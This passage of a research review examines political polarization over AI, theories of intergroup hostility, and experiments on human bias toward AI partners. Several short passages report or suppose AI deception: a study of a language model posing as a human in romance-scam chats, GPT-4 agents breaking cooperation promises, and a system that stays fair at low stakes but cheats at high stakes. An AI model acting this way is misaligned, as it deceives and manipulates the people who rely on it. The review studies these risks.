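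The parties could still divide over AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Republicans viewed them more favourably and Democrats much less favourably. Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divisions in North America, which politicians could exploit.

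It isn't obvious which party would become the "anti-AI" one. According to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but the latest figures were almost identical, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Party leaders may be able to change these opinions quickly, since many voters have not yet learned which position goes with their party.

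### An experiment in politicizing AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when a politician makes AI an issue. They surveyed 11,418 people (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy) in October and early November 2024. Parties in these countries had said little about AI and automation, even though voters seemed worried.

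The researchers randomly assigned 3,304 people to read no political message, and the others to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. Participants could continue only after correctly answering questions about their statement.

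Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. The answers of people who had read no statement showed widespread concern that a politician could use. Of this group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition (17% the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one).

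The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The statements changed people's views on policy but didn't make them more willing to act. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement reduced support for the optimistic one. As a result, the balanced petition's share among those still willing to sign rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 points after the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues interpret this as a fall in polarization, which they measured by how often people chose the two more extreme petitions.

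The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. Only people who had started out pessimistic became less keen on intervention after reading the optimistic statement. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. In a hostile political climate, people might instead dismiss a message from the other side, or hold their own view more firmly after reading it.

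Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties avoid AI as an issue because voters hold moderate views and nobody knows who will win or lose from it. A party has to know who the losers are before it can promise to defend them. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*. The pessimistic statement, which an angry politician would probably choose, had no clear effect on willingness to sign and increased demand for intervention the most.

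Some people did become more polarized after reading a statement, including those over 65, those not in work, education or training, those with negative feelings about technology, and those whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. If AI puts more people out of work, the public may come to resemble these groups more than the average participant in 2024.

When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again in December and January, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy views. Only about 3% of the original sample had signed a petition on Change.org, and 52% of those had signed the balanced one.

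A single message from an invented politician is a mild form of politicization. Real campaigns repeat their messages for months, attach them to parties that voters already love or hate, and attack opponents by name. Few British voters cared much about the EU before the Brexit referendum, so a similar experiment in 2014 might have given equally reassuring results.

Politicians have also taken more interest in AI since 2024. Gizmodo described it as a major battleground in the campaign for the 2026 midterm elections, in which technology companies spent heavily on favoured candidates. But *What the public really thinks about AI* cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which only 3% of people mentioned technology, AI or social media when asked to name five problems for the government to prioritize in 2026.

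### Feelings about people on the other side

No published study appears to have asked supporters and opponents of AI to rate each other on a feeling thermometer, or how they would feel if their child married someone from the other side. The Annenberg, Wisconsin and Family Studies surveys measured opinions of AI and AI policy. AIMS also measured beliefs about AI minds and concern for AI welfare. Battiston's team measured political engagement and defined polarization by which petition people chose. None of these studies can show whether people dislike those who disagree with them about AI.

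Researchers have measured this kind of dislike on other issues. Dametto, Hechler and von Scheve (2026) surveyed Germans concerned about climate change (2,477 people) or asylum policy (3,177) before the 2021 election, and asked how they felt about supporters and opponents of progressive policies. They found two affectively polarized groups. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) includes a survey in which 1,800 Americans rated people who shared their position on a political issue an average of 47 points warmer than people who opposed it. This gap suggests that people can feel much colder towards someone because of a single opinion, but it doesn't measure hostility between AI camps, because the study was about campaigns that use AI to contact voters.

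Neumann argues that a policy position, such as opposition to vaccination, can become an identity and lead to hostility. "Pro-AI" and "anti-AI" could become identities in the same way, and researchers could test for this by adapting the questions about attachment that Hobolt and colleagues asked Leavers and Remainers. They would also need to compare feelings about ordinary people on the other side with feelings about AI companies and their executives, because someone can loathe an AI executive without minding a colleague who uses a chatbot.

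In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered an experiment that would test part of this process. Participants first report what they expect from AI, and some then reflect on their economic or cultural identity. Wang will examine whether this reflection changes their opinions about AI and how they divide donations between organizations. The results could show whether identity shapes opinions about AI, but not whether people dislike those with different opinions.

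Insults aimed at people for using AI, or for refusing to use it, would be better evidence that human camps are becoming hostile than slurs against chatbots or protests against data centres. Those slurs and protests are evidence that people dislike AI or oppose a policy.

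## Could identity salience alone turn different interests into hostile blocs?

Identity salience alone probably couldn't turn humans and AI systems into hostile blocs, though it could make them less willing to compromise. Voters may reject a fair deal because they don't care about the other side. To count as hostile, a bloc must be willing to accept losses of its own to make the other side lose, and there is little evidence that human groups do this just because they notice that they differ. The best-known cases of hostility also involved a contest only one side could win and people in charge who encouraged the quarrel.

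### The case that salience is enough

Suppose humans and AI systems both have votes, and parliament must divide the output of a new power station between homes and data centres. The two groups want different things, but one plan would benefit both. If voters think of the decision as humans against AI systems, they may start to judge each plan by which side comes out ahead. Some will then prefer a plan that gives their own side less and the other side even less over one that helps both equally. The other side sees this as an attack and does the same, so on this argument the two groups can become hostile without any earlier grievance.

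Tajfel and Turner describe an experiment by Turner and Brown that provides some support for this. Children divided payments between their own group and another, and each child received an equal share of their group's money. The wish for the biggest possible lead over the other group influenced their choices most, even though it lost them money. The boys in Tajfel's experiments had not lost money this way. The children also discriminated more against a group whose performance they could compare with their own.

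Brexit identities are further evidence, because within a few years millions of people took sides on a question that few had cared about before.

### A worked example

The power station example can show how much hostility the argument requires. Suppose a voter values each plan at their own group's gain plus *w* times the other group's gain. If *w* is 1, the voter cares about both groups equally. If it is 0, they care only about their own. Anything in between is ingroup favouritism. If *w* is negative, the voter counts the other group's gain as a loss. The numbers below are illustrative.

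| Plan | Own group's gain | Other group's gain | Value to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4*w* |
| One-sided plan | 5 | −3 | 5 − 3*w* |
| Harmful plan | −1 | −4 | −1 − 4*w* |

The voter prefers the compromise to the one-sided plan if 4 + 4*w* is greater than 5 − 3*w*, which is true when *w* is above 1/7, or about 0.14. A voter who cares five times as much about their own group as about the other has a *w* of 0.2. They value the compromise at 4.8 and the one-sided plan at 4.4, so they choose the compromise despite strong favouritism.

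The harmful plan leaves the voter's own group worse off by 1 and the other group worse off by 4. A voter prefers it to leaving things as they are only if −1 − 4*w* is greater than 0, so *w* must be below −1/4. Favouritism alone cannot produce this preference, because it only brings *w* closer to zero.

Voters with a *w* between −1/4 and 1/7 reject the compromise but wouldn't accept a loss to hurt the other side. They include people who are indifferent to the other group. Salience could therefore do a lot of damage without producing hostility. If it lowered the average voter's *w* from 0.2 to 0.1, parliament might drop a plan worth a total of 8 to the two groups for one worth 2.

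A bigger conflict of interest can have the same effect without any change in attitudes. If the one-sided plan gave the voter's group 9 instead of 5, the voter would choose the compromise only if *w* were above 5/7. The compromise would still produce more in total, but most people who favoured their own group even moderately would vote against it.

Self-interest can also protect the compromise. Suppose that if talks fail, one group will impose its own one-sided plan. A group with a probability *p* of winning can expect to gain 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 3. This is more than the 4 it would get from the compromise only if *p* is above 7/8. Voters who care only about their own side should therefore accept the compromise unless they are very confident of winning, as a group with a permanent majority would be.

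The same formula applies to the experiments. A boy who gave 7 points to his own group and 1 to the other, when he could have given them 19 and 25, acted as if his *w* were below −1/2. But players in Halevy's game rarely harmed the other group, even though doing so cost nothing extra. This is more direct evidence that few of them had a negative *w*.

The formula is too simple to describe real people, who may also care about equality or have a different *w* for each member of the other group. It also doesn't distinguish malice from a wish to be ahead. A voter with a *w* of −1 cares only about their group's lead and may have no ill will toward the other group, but would still vote for the harmful plan because it puts their group ahead by 3.

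### The Robbers Cave camp

One possible explanation for *w* falling below zero is realistic conflict theory, Sherif's view that hostility comes from real conflicts of interest. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes his best-known test of it, a summer camp he and his colleagues ran in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma.

The 22 boys were about 11 years old and had never met. The researchers chose boys from stable, middle-class families who did well at school, so that troubled children or differences in background couldn't explain any hostility. At first, the boys lived in two separate groups, which became the Rattlers and the Eagles. The staff then announced a tournament with events such as baseball and tug-of-war. The winning group would receive a trophy, and each of its members would receive a medal and a knife.

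The boys traded insults at the first baseball game. That evening, the Eagles lost a tug-of-war and burned the Rattlers' flag. The next morning, the Rattlers seized the Eagles' flag, and staff had to break up fights. Burning a flag won no points, so the boys were doing more than trying to win the prizes. They had given three cheers for the losers after the first contests, but this sportsmanship faded during the tournament, and eventually both groups wanted nothing more to do with each other.

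Hostility continued when the staff brought the groups together for meals and films. It declined only after the boys had faced a series of problems that neither group could solve alone.

Sherif and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the contest from that of the group identities, because they had no comparison camp in which two groups knew about each other but had nothing to compete for. What happened before the tournament could be read as evidence that salience is enough. When the staff told the groups about each other, both immediately wanted a contest. The Rattlers resented strangers playing on "their" ball field, and several made threats against anyone who bothered their flag. But wanting to beat another team at baseball isn't the same as wanting to hurt it, and one Eagle suggested that they might make friends.

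*The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) argues that the staff also played a large part. They let food fights and name-calling continue, and they adjusted scores to keep the contest close, as Sherif's team reported. Sherif's team wrote that one of the boys found the matches for the flag-burning, but Perry writes that staff supplied them. O. J. Harvey, who organized the camp, had picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig's point that the experiment involved three groups, including the staff.

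Boys at an earlier camp, held in New York State in 1953, also competed in two teams, and staff tried to provoke them. The staff pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other, and when the winners of a game praised their opponents' sportsmanship, a counsellor called them "soft". But both teams accused the staff of favouritism, and one boy found a notebook of observations about them. Sherif's team ended the study once the boys blamed the camp's management for the friction. Some later writers have claimed that an earlier camp had to close because the boys became so hostile to each other, but Dublin Review of Books' *Them and Us* reports that Perry rejects this.

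Perry's account weakens the claim that a contest is enough to make ordinary boys hate each other. It weakens the claim that salient identities alone are enough even more, because the boys in 1953 had group identities, a contest and adults provoking them, and still directed much of their anger at the adults. If AI systems had political standing, the companies that built them and the politicians who campaigned against them might play a role similar to that of the camp staff. Voters who noticed this might blame those companies and politicians instead of the AI systems.

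### Allies in Zambia, rivals in Malawi

In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, Posner (2004) studied the Chewas and the Tumbukas, two peoples who live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi. A British company drew the border in 1891 without regard to who lived there, so Posner could compare the same cultural difference in two political systems.

In 2001, Posner's team interviewed 180 people in two Chewa villages and two Tumbuka villages. Each pair had one village in Zambia and one in Malawi, less than 15 kilometres apart. People on both sides described similar differences between Chewas and Tumbukas, such as their languages, dances and marriage payments. A Tumbuka bride's parents traditionally ask for seven cows, while a Chewa bride's parents ask for a chicken. Those who mentioned any differences named an average of 1.66 in Zambia and 1.70 in Malawi. But their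 attitudes towards the other group were very different:

| Answer | Zambia | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Said something negative about the other group when asked how the groups differed | 2% | 14% |
| Thought other villagers wouldn't vote for a presidential candidate from the other group | 21% | 61% |
| Wouldn't vote for such a candidate themselves | 24% | 45% |
| Wouldn't marry someone from the other group | 24% | 55% |
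| Said people locally frowned on such marriages | 6% | 38% |

People who named more differences were no more hostile than those who named fewer, so being aware of a cultural difference doesn't seem enough to turn it into a political division.

Posner attributes the difference to the size of the groups. In both countries, politicians need large coalitions to win control of jobs, roads, schools and clinics. Chewas were 28% of Malawi's population and Tumbukas 12%, so each group was big enough to be worth mobilizing. In Zambia they were 7% and 4%, so politicians appealed to both as "Easterners", a group that made up just over 20% of the country. When Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, did this in 1991, he won 75% of the vote in two mainly Chewa districts and 81% in two mainly Tumbuka ones, compared with 16% outside Eastern Province. In 1994, Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, warned Chewas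 that Tumbukas were a threat, and hardly anyone voted across the ethnic line.

It is hard to be sure that group size caused the difference, because Posner compared only two countries and they had very different leaders. Banda had spent thirty years steering investment towards Chewas and discriminating against other groups, particularly Tumbukas. Posner replies that this favouritism doesn't explain why Banda chose that division over others. But it could explain why people on either side resented each other, since a Tumbuka who had lost a job because of it had a stronger reason for hostility than the group label alone.

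This case may also support the salience argument. When people thought about politics, they had "Chewa" and "Tumbuka" in mind in Malawi and "Easterner" in Zambia, and hostility followed the salient identity. But in Malawi the identity became salient along with a struggle over jobs and a president who benefited from the division, so we can't tell from the comparison what salience would have done without them.

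Even in Malawi, the two groups don't fit the definition of hostile blocs very well. Posner reports that their hostility had never led to outright violence. In 1999, the main Chewa and Tumbuka parties allied behind a single presidential candidate, although most voters stayed loyal to their own party in the parliamentary election. Party leaders who cared mainly about making the other group lose would probably not have formed this alliance.

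If Posner's explanation also applies to AI systems, the number of AI voters could matter more than how different they are from humans. Politicians would gain little by campaigning for or against a group with 1% of the vote, unless an election was very close, but a group with 30% could decide who governs. AI systems could reach that share much faster than any human population if the law gave each copy a vote. This is conjecture, since Posner's evidence comes from human groups in two countries.

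### How rarely difference leads to violence

Neighbouring groups with different languages, religions and customs live in peace much more often than journalists and scholars of ethnic conflict tend to suggest. Fearon and Laitin tried to explain this peace in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). Posner cites their estimate that Africa had seen only one case of ethnic violence for every 2,000 that would be expected from cultural differences alone. Fearon and Laitin later found, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), that countries with more ethnic or religious diversity had been no more likely to experience significant civil violence since the 1950s, once they accounted for income per person.

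These findings make it hard to argue that a noticeable difference between groups is usually enough to cause violence. But most hostile voters never become violent, so hostile voting could be common even where violence is rare. A diverse country may also contain dozens of small groups, while a division between humans and AI systems would have only two sides. Brewer thought two-sided divisions encourage people to compare the groups and see their interests as opposed.

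Fearon and Laitin argued that formal and informal institutions usually stop disputes between individuals from spreading to their groups. If a man steals a cow from the next village, and his own village punishes him and returns the cow, the owner's neighbours have no reason to take revenge on everyone there. A similar arrangement for AI systems would need a way to identify which system had done wrong and make it, or whoever was responsible for it, repair the harm. Without one, people might blame AI systems in general for one system's fraud. Identity salience would then matter more, because people would know nothing about the culprit except that it was an AI.

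### Changing groups, stability and legitimacy

Tajfel and Turner thought that conflict between unequal groups depends on beliefs about whether people can move from one group to the other, whether the difference in status could change, and whether it is fair. They expected a lower-status group to reject its position fastest when its members couldn't leave and saw the difference as changeable and unfair. Their evidence comes from human groups, and nobody appears to have tested these conditions between humans and AI systems.

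Humans and AI systems can't join each other's group, which suggests a risk of conflict, but members of either could still side with the other politically. For example, a human could vote for AI rights, and an AI system could oppose them. The Rattlers and Eagles couldn't switch sides like this during their tournament, because any boy who helped the other team would have hurt his own team's chances of winning.

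Tajfel and Turner explain stability with the example of two football teams that finish first and second in their league. Everyone agrees which team did better, but the teams remain rivals because next season could end differently. The ranking of humans and AI systems also looks like it could change. AI systems have little legal status now, but their abilities are improving quickly, and a law that gave them votes would show that their status could change too.

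The experimental evidence on stability is less clear than the theory. Turner had 144 students discuss an issue in groups of three and then rate their own group's work and another's. When he told them that arts students were definitely better at the task than science students, groups from the same field showed more bias against each other than groups from different fields did. When he left the ranking open, they didn't. Arts students, who thought of the task as a test of something they valued, also showed more bias than science students. The task was supposed to measure verbal intelligence, so people who take pride in their writing may be especially keen to rank humans above language models, though giving a biased rating is much less serious than casting a hostile vote.

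Legitimacy may matter most for politics. Tajfel and Turner cite evidence that groups can accept defeat when they consider a contest fair. Human voters might accept losing to AI voters if they thought the rules were fair, but they would have good reason to object if a company could create a million more voters overnight. They could object to such rules without disliking AI systems.

A dominant group that believes it deserves its position may become hostile when others challenge it. Tajfel and Turner's example is the American South after the Civil War. White Southerners had described enslaved people as "childlike", but switched to openly hostile stereotypes once those people were free and threatened white Southerners' position. People who now think of AI systems as helpful assistants could change their view in a similar way if those systems began to demand rights. This comparison is speculative.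 It is also limited, because enslaved people suffered a terrible injustice and nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer one.

It is even less clear whether AI systems would resent low status. Researchers haven't established that language models want to think well of themselves, and mistreatment had no consistent effect on favouritism in Chen's experiments. Humans could therefore become hostile to AI systems that aren't hostile to them.

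All three conditions could make conflict between humans and AI systems more likely, but they involve more than salience, because they also involve a dispute over who should have power and whether they deserve it. Tajfel and Turner saw no reason to think that wanting to stand out from another group must lead to conflict. They suggested that hostility would develop when one group prevented the other from improving its standing, and noted that this still needed testing.

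### Uniformity and family ties

In an intense conflict, people tend to see members of the other group as interchangeable, which might be partly true of AI systems. If ten thousand copies of one model voted the same way, "the AI vote" would be an accurate description, and human voters could face a real bloc even if the AI systems had no hostility towards them. But the experiments on favouritism found that different models can behave very differently, so it would be a mistake to judge them all by one developer's product. We can only guess whether voters would keep those differences in mind during an angry campaign.

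Humans and AI systems also have no family ties. Among humans, marriages across a division can give people on both sides the same grandchildren to worry about. The lack of such ties might make conflict with AI systems more likely, but Posner's survey suggests that groups can get along without many of them. Only 7% of the Zambians and 5% of the Malawians he interviewed had married into the other group, yet the Zambians were much friendlier to it than the Malawians were.

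Friendships, jobs and political parties could connect humans and AI systems. Brewer thought that people depend less on any one group when they belong to several that only partly overlap. She and a colleague asked more than 200 American students which groups mattered most to their identity, and found that their religious, ethnic, gender and political memberships were almost unrelated. But even people who worked or campaigned alongside AI systems would probably have only humans in their families and churches, so the division between humans and AI systems would line up with some of the groups people care about most.

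Dependence on AI systems may not create goodwill either. Brewer argued that people who expect to rely on a group they distrust can become more hostile, because they fear that it will exploit them. This seems to conflict with Robbers Cave, where relying on each other made the groups of boys friendlier. One difference is that the boys could see that the other group was doing its share of the work. People may find that harder to judge when an AI system runs their power grid.

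Brewer's work also gives a reason to doubt that people would feel enough loyalty to humanity to form a hostile bloc. In her theory, people want to belong to a group but also to feel distinct, so they become most attached to fairly small groups with clear boundaries. Humanity has billions of members and has never had a political rival. AI voters might make being human feel more distinctive, but a politician who asked people to put humanity first would still compete with their loyalties to family, nation and party.

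## What weakens bias between humans and AI systems?

Bias against AI systems seems to weaken most when people deal with a system that behaves fairly and know that it is an AI, so they can give it credit for what it does. A likeable manner isn't enough, and people often exploit an AI that always cooperates. The supporting experiments are short games played for small sums. The improvement may also not last, since research on political dislike shows that better feelings can fade within weeks.

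### Fair agents

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, describe the experiment with fair language-model agents mentioned earlier. In it, 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. The two players exchanged messages before choosing. If both cooperated, each earned 70 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the partner earned 10. Exploiting a cooperative partner earned a student only 10 points more than cooperating, worth 0.6 yuan, or about eight US cents.

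The AI partners ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers instructed some to be selfish, some to be cooperative and some to be fair. The fair agents were to balance their own interest against the common one while slightly favouring their own. Students who knew what kind of partner they had cooperated about as often with fair agents as with humans (*d* = 0.11, which could be chance). They cooperated less with cooperative agents than with humans (*d* = 0.52), and much less with selfish ones (*d* = 0.97). The pattern was similar when students knew only that their partners might be machines.

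Students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likeable than humans, but took advantage of them more. How much students cooperated depended most on how much they expected other participants to cooperate. Those expectations were highest with fair agents, higher than with humans.

The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, usually to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues think this helped, because people respect a partner who is willing to cooperate but won't be taken advantage of. The experiment can't establish that, since the three kinds of agent also wrote different messages. Some of the penalty may also have remained. Students generally broke promises to agents more often than promises to humans, but they reached more agreements with fair agents than with humans, which could have offset this.

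### Learning whom to trust

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people who chose between human and AI partners. A conference paper, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, describes two of them in detail. A "selector" started each round with 10 points and could ask two candidates a question. The selector then either kept the points or invested them in one of the candidates, who received 30 points and returned as many as they liked.

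Some candidates were people, and others were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots returned about 19 points on average and the people about 12, so a selector who always chose a bot would have nearly doubled their money. When the bots weren't labeled, selectors chose bots and people equally often. The bots' messages were more than twice as long as people's, but selectors didn't realize there were two kinds of candidate. They underestimated how much the bots returned and, over time, attributed some of the bots' high returns to people.

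When labels showed which players were bots, selectors who invested chose a human 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% in the last five. By the final round, they expected about 18 points from a bot and 13 from a person. The labels therefore hurt the bots at first and helped them later. The evidence for each shift is modest because it comes from only 15 groups of players.

In a 2019 experiment by Bonnefon and colleagues, by contrast, bias persisted however cooperative the bots were, as Scientific American reported in *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*. Jiang's selectors may have learned because they could compare bots with people and earned more by choosing bots. The labels they saw also reflected a real difference in behaviour. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, people controlled every player, so there was no such difference to discover, and the gap didn't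 clearly change over ten rounds.

However, choosing a profitable partner doesn't require treating it well. The machine penalty is largest when generosity requires a sacrifice, and Jiang's selectors gave up nothing for the bots' benefit. They might still have exploited the bots they chose in a different game.

### What other people seem to approve of

A person may treat a bot badly because nobody else seems to mind. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, examined this in five studies with 7,917 people. In their game, a Helper could split some money equally with a Beneficiary or keep it all. A Punisher could then give up a quarter of their own money to make a selfish Helper lose half of theirs. Finally, a Trustor who knew what the Helper had done decided how much to invest in the Helper.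 The table shows what happened when the Helper was a person:

| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a Helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
| Share of money Trustors invested in a Helper who had shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share of money Trustors invested in a Helper who had not | 14% | 27% |

Trustors invested 54 percentage points more in Helpers who had shared with a person than in those who had not, but sharing with a bot raised investment by only 36 points. The effect was smaller mostly because Trustors were more forgiving of people who had given a bot nothing. People who are mean to bots therefore risk less punishment and less damage to their reputation.

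In the third study, Trustors who thought more people agreed that Helpers should share rewarded sharing more. The researchers then told some Trustors about this agreement. In one study, Trustors who read that 93% of people thought Helpers should share gave bots a bigger reward for sharing with humans (55 points, up from 44). In another, Trustors who read that a majority thought so gave people a bigger reward for sharing with bots (46 points, compared with 37 without the message). But the 93% message had no clear effect on rewards for people who shared with bots, and the majority message had none on rewards for bots that shared with humans. The researchers also left out participants who didn't believe the message, which may have made it look more effective than it was.

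### Agents that give to the other side

*Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism* (Igwe and Durrheim, 2024) studied whether artificial agents could reduce favouritism between human groups. Students played in two groups of four, and in each round every player gave a token to a player of their choice, who could be themselves. The students believed that all the players were human.

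In the first study, 280 students played with 120 agents that always gave to the other group. Groups with fewer agents tended to receive more of these gifts, and their students showed less favouritism than students in groups with more agents. Students didn't copy the agents in their own group. They gave these agents about a third less than they gave one another, and rated them as less fair. Igwe and Durrheim conclude that the agents reinforced favouritism in their own group. But every game in this study included agents, so there was no game without them for comparison.

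The second study had 360 students and 120 agents that adapted to the other players. The agents used a machine-learning model to predict which outsiders would return a gift, and gave to them. When there was no suitable outsider, they gave to their own group, which received about 30% of their tokens. Favouritism was lower than in games without agents and fell over the 15 rounds. When only one group had agents, most of the reduction came from the other group, whose members had received the gifts. People returned favours but still didn't imitate the agents. They also rated the agents as fairer and more human than the human players.

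Because the agents were secret, these results provide little evidence about bias against AI. But they suggest that someone who helps the other side, such as a human campaigning for AI systems, needs to keep helping their own side.

### Contact between human groups

According to Gordon Allport's contact theory, prejudice falls when members of different groups meet under good conditions. The groups need equal status in the situation, a shared goal, cooperation to reach it and the support of authorities or custom. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, note that contact typically reduces prejudice in reviews of many studies. But there is less evidence that large-scale programmes cause such a reduction, and researchers still disagree about which conditions matter.

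Other treatments try to reduce political dislike without having people from the two sides meet. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024) compared such treatments among 32,059 Americans. Many reduced dislike of the other party. The most effective showed people sympathetic, relatable individuals with different political beliefs, or emphasized an identity that both parties shared. Humans and AI systems would need a shared identity other than being human, such as belonging to the same city.

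Voelkel and colleagues found that different treatments worked best against support for undemocratic practices. The strongest corrected people's mistaken beliefs about their opponents' views or highlighted the danger of democracy collapsing. If this also applied to AI systems, the best way to make people like them might not be the best way to protect any rights they had.

The evidence is mixed on how long such improvements last. In *How to reduce partisan animosity*, Grossmann (2023) introduces an interview with Robb Willer, one of the megastudy's researchers, by saying that the effects lasted. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most of the improvements had disappeared within about a month.

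Kim's team had 1,983 American partisans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed with the participant. Beforehand, people rated their own party an average of 47.5 points warmer than the other. The table shows how each conversation changed that gap, compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them:

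| Chatbot | Change in the gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points | Warmer towards the other party |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points | Cooler towards their own party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points | Warmer towards the other party |

The effect in the last row vanished when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Even the result in the second row is a doubtful success, because the gap shrank without people feeling much warmer towards their opponents. When 1,627 of the participants answered another survey at least four weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect any of these differences in party feeling. Participants also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have more of them.

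A single chat of up to four exchanges is a weak form of contact, and regular contact might have a longer-lasting effect. The experiment measured feelings about human political parties, so it doesn't show whether people who warmed to Republicans after a chatbot spoke as one also warmed to chatbots.

### Could contact work between humans and AI systems?

Equal status may be the hardest of Allport's conditions to meet. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. The students in Wang's experiment exploited cooperative agents even though the agents had the same choices and payoffs as they did. A law giving AI systems an equal vote couldn't make people feel any obligation to them. Equal status is also hard to establish because most people meet AI systems as assistants that take instructions from them.

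Shared goals are easier to arrange, at least within a team. As mentioned earlier, people treated robot teammates better than human opponents. Humans and AI systems can share a goal at work, but they have a reason to compete when a parliament has to divide electricity between homes and data centres. People would also need to see what the AI systems contributed for cooperation to reduce bias. Without labels, Jiang's selectors gave some of the credit to the wrong candidates.

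The law that gave AI systems political standing could provide support from authorities. Makovi's results suggest that people also care whether others approve. If most voters opposed the law, officials couldn't truthfully tell them it had a consensus behind it.

Contact also has to change how people see AI systems as a group. Wang's students and Jiang's selectors could reasonably apply what they had learned from earlier agents to new ones, because each participant's agents all ran on the same model and behaved similarly. Models from rival companies can differ much more, so people might learn, perhaps rightly, to trust one company's systems but not AI systems in general.

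### Warmth by design

Companies can make people feel warmly towards an AI system without making the system fairer. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes research in which people generally preferred investment advice from their romantic partner to advice from an AI. Feeling that an adviser cared about them mattered more than confidence in its analysis. Giving the AI a name made people less averse to its advice, although a name doesn't make the advice better. Humanlike cues don't always work. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which humanlike faces and emotional expressions had little effect on cooperation.

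*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied scams in which a criminal builds a romantic relationship with a victim before asking for money. Participants exchanged messages with a human operator and a language model, both presented as people. They trusted the language model more and did what it asked 46% of the time, significantly more often than they did for the human. Only 22 people took part, but the results show why reducing people's bias isn't always good for them. If AI systems could vote, a company might use the same methods to win public support for its own systems and gain political power through them.

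One reply is that trust should match how a system behaves, which researchers call calibrated trust. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) note in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* that appropriate reliance on AI works better than too much or too little trust. By this standard, winning trust with a false identity or a show of affection is manipulation, but earning it by openly treating people well is not. Jiang's and Wang's results did not depend on deceiving people about what they were dealing with. Jiang's labels brought people's expectations of the bots closer to the truth, and Wang's fair agents won cooperation from students who knew the agents were machines.

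This reply works only if people can tell whether a system will keep behaving well. Developers design a system's behaviour as well as its name and face, and Wang's team instructed even the fair agents to write persuasive messages. A system could also be fair when little money is at stake and cheat when there is more. A label saying "AI" doesn't show who the system works for. To judge whether it deserves their trust, people would need to know who gains from its decisions and how it has behaved when cheating would have been profitable.
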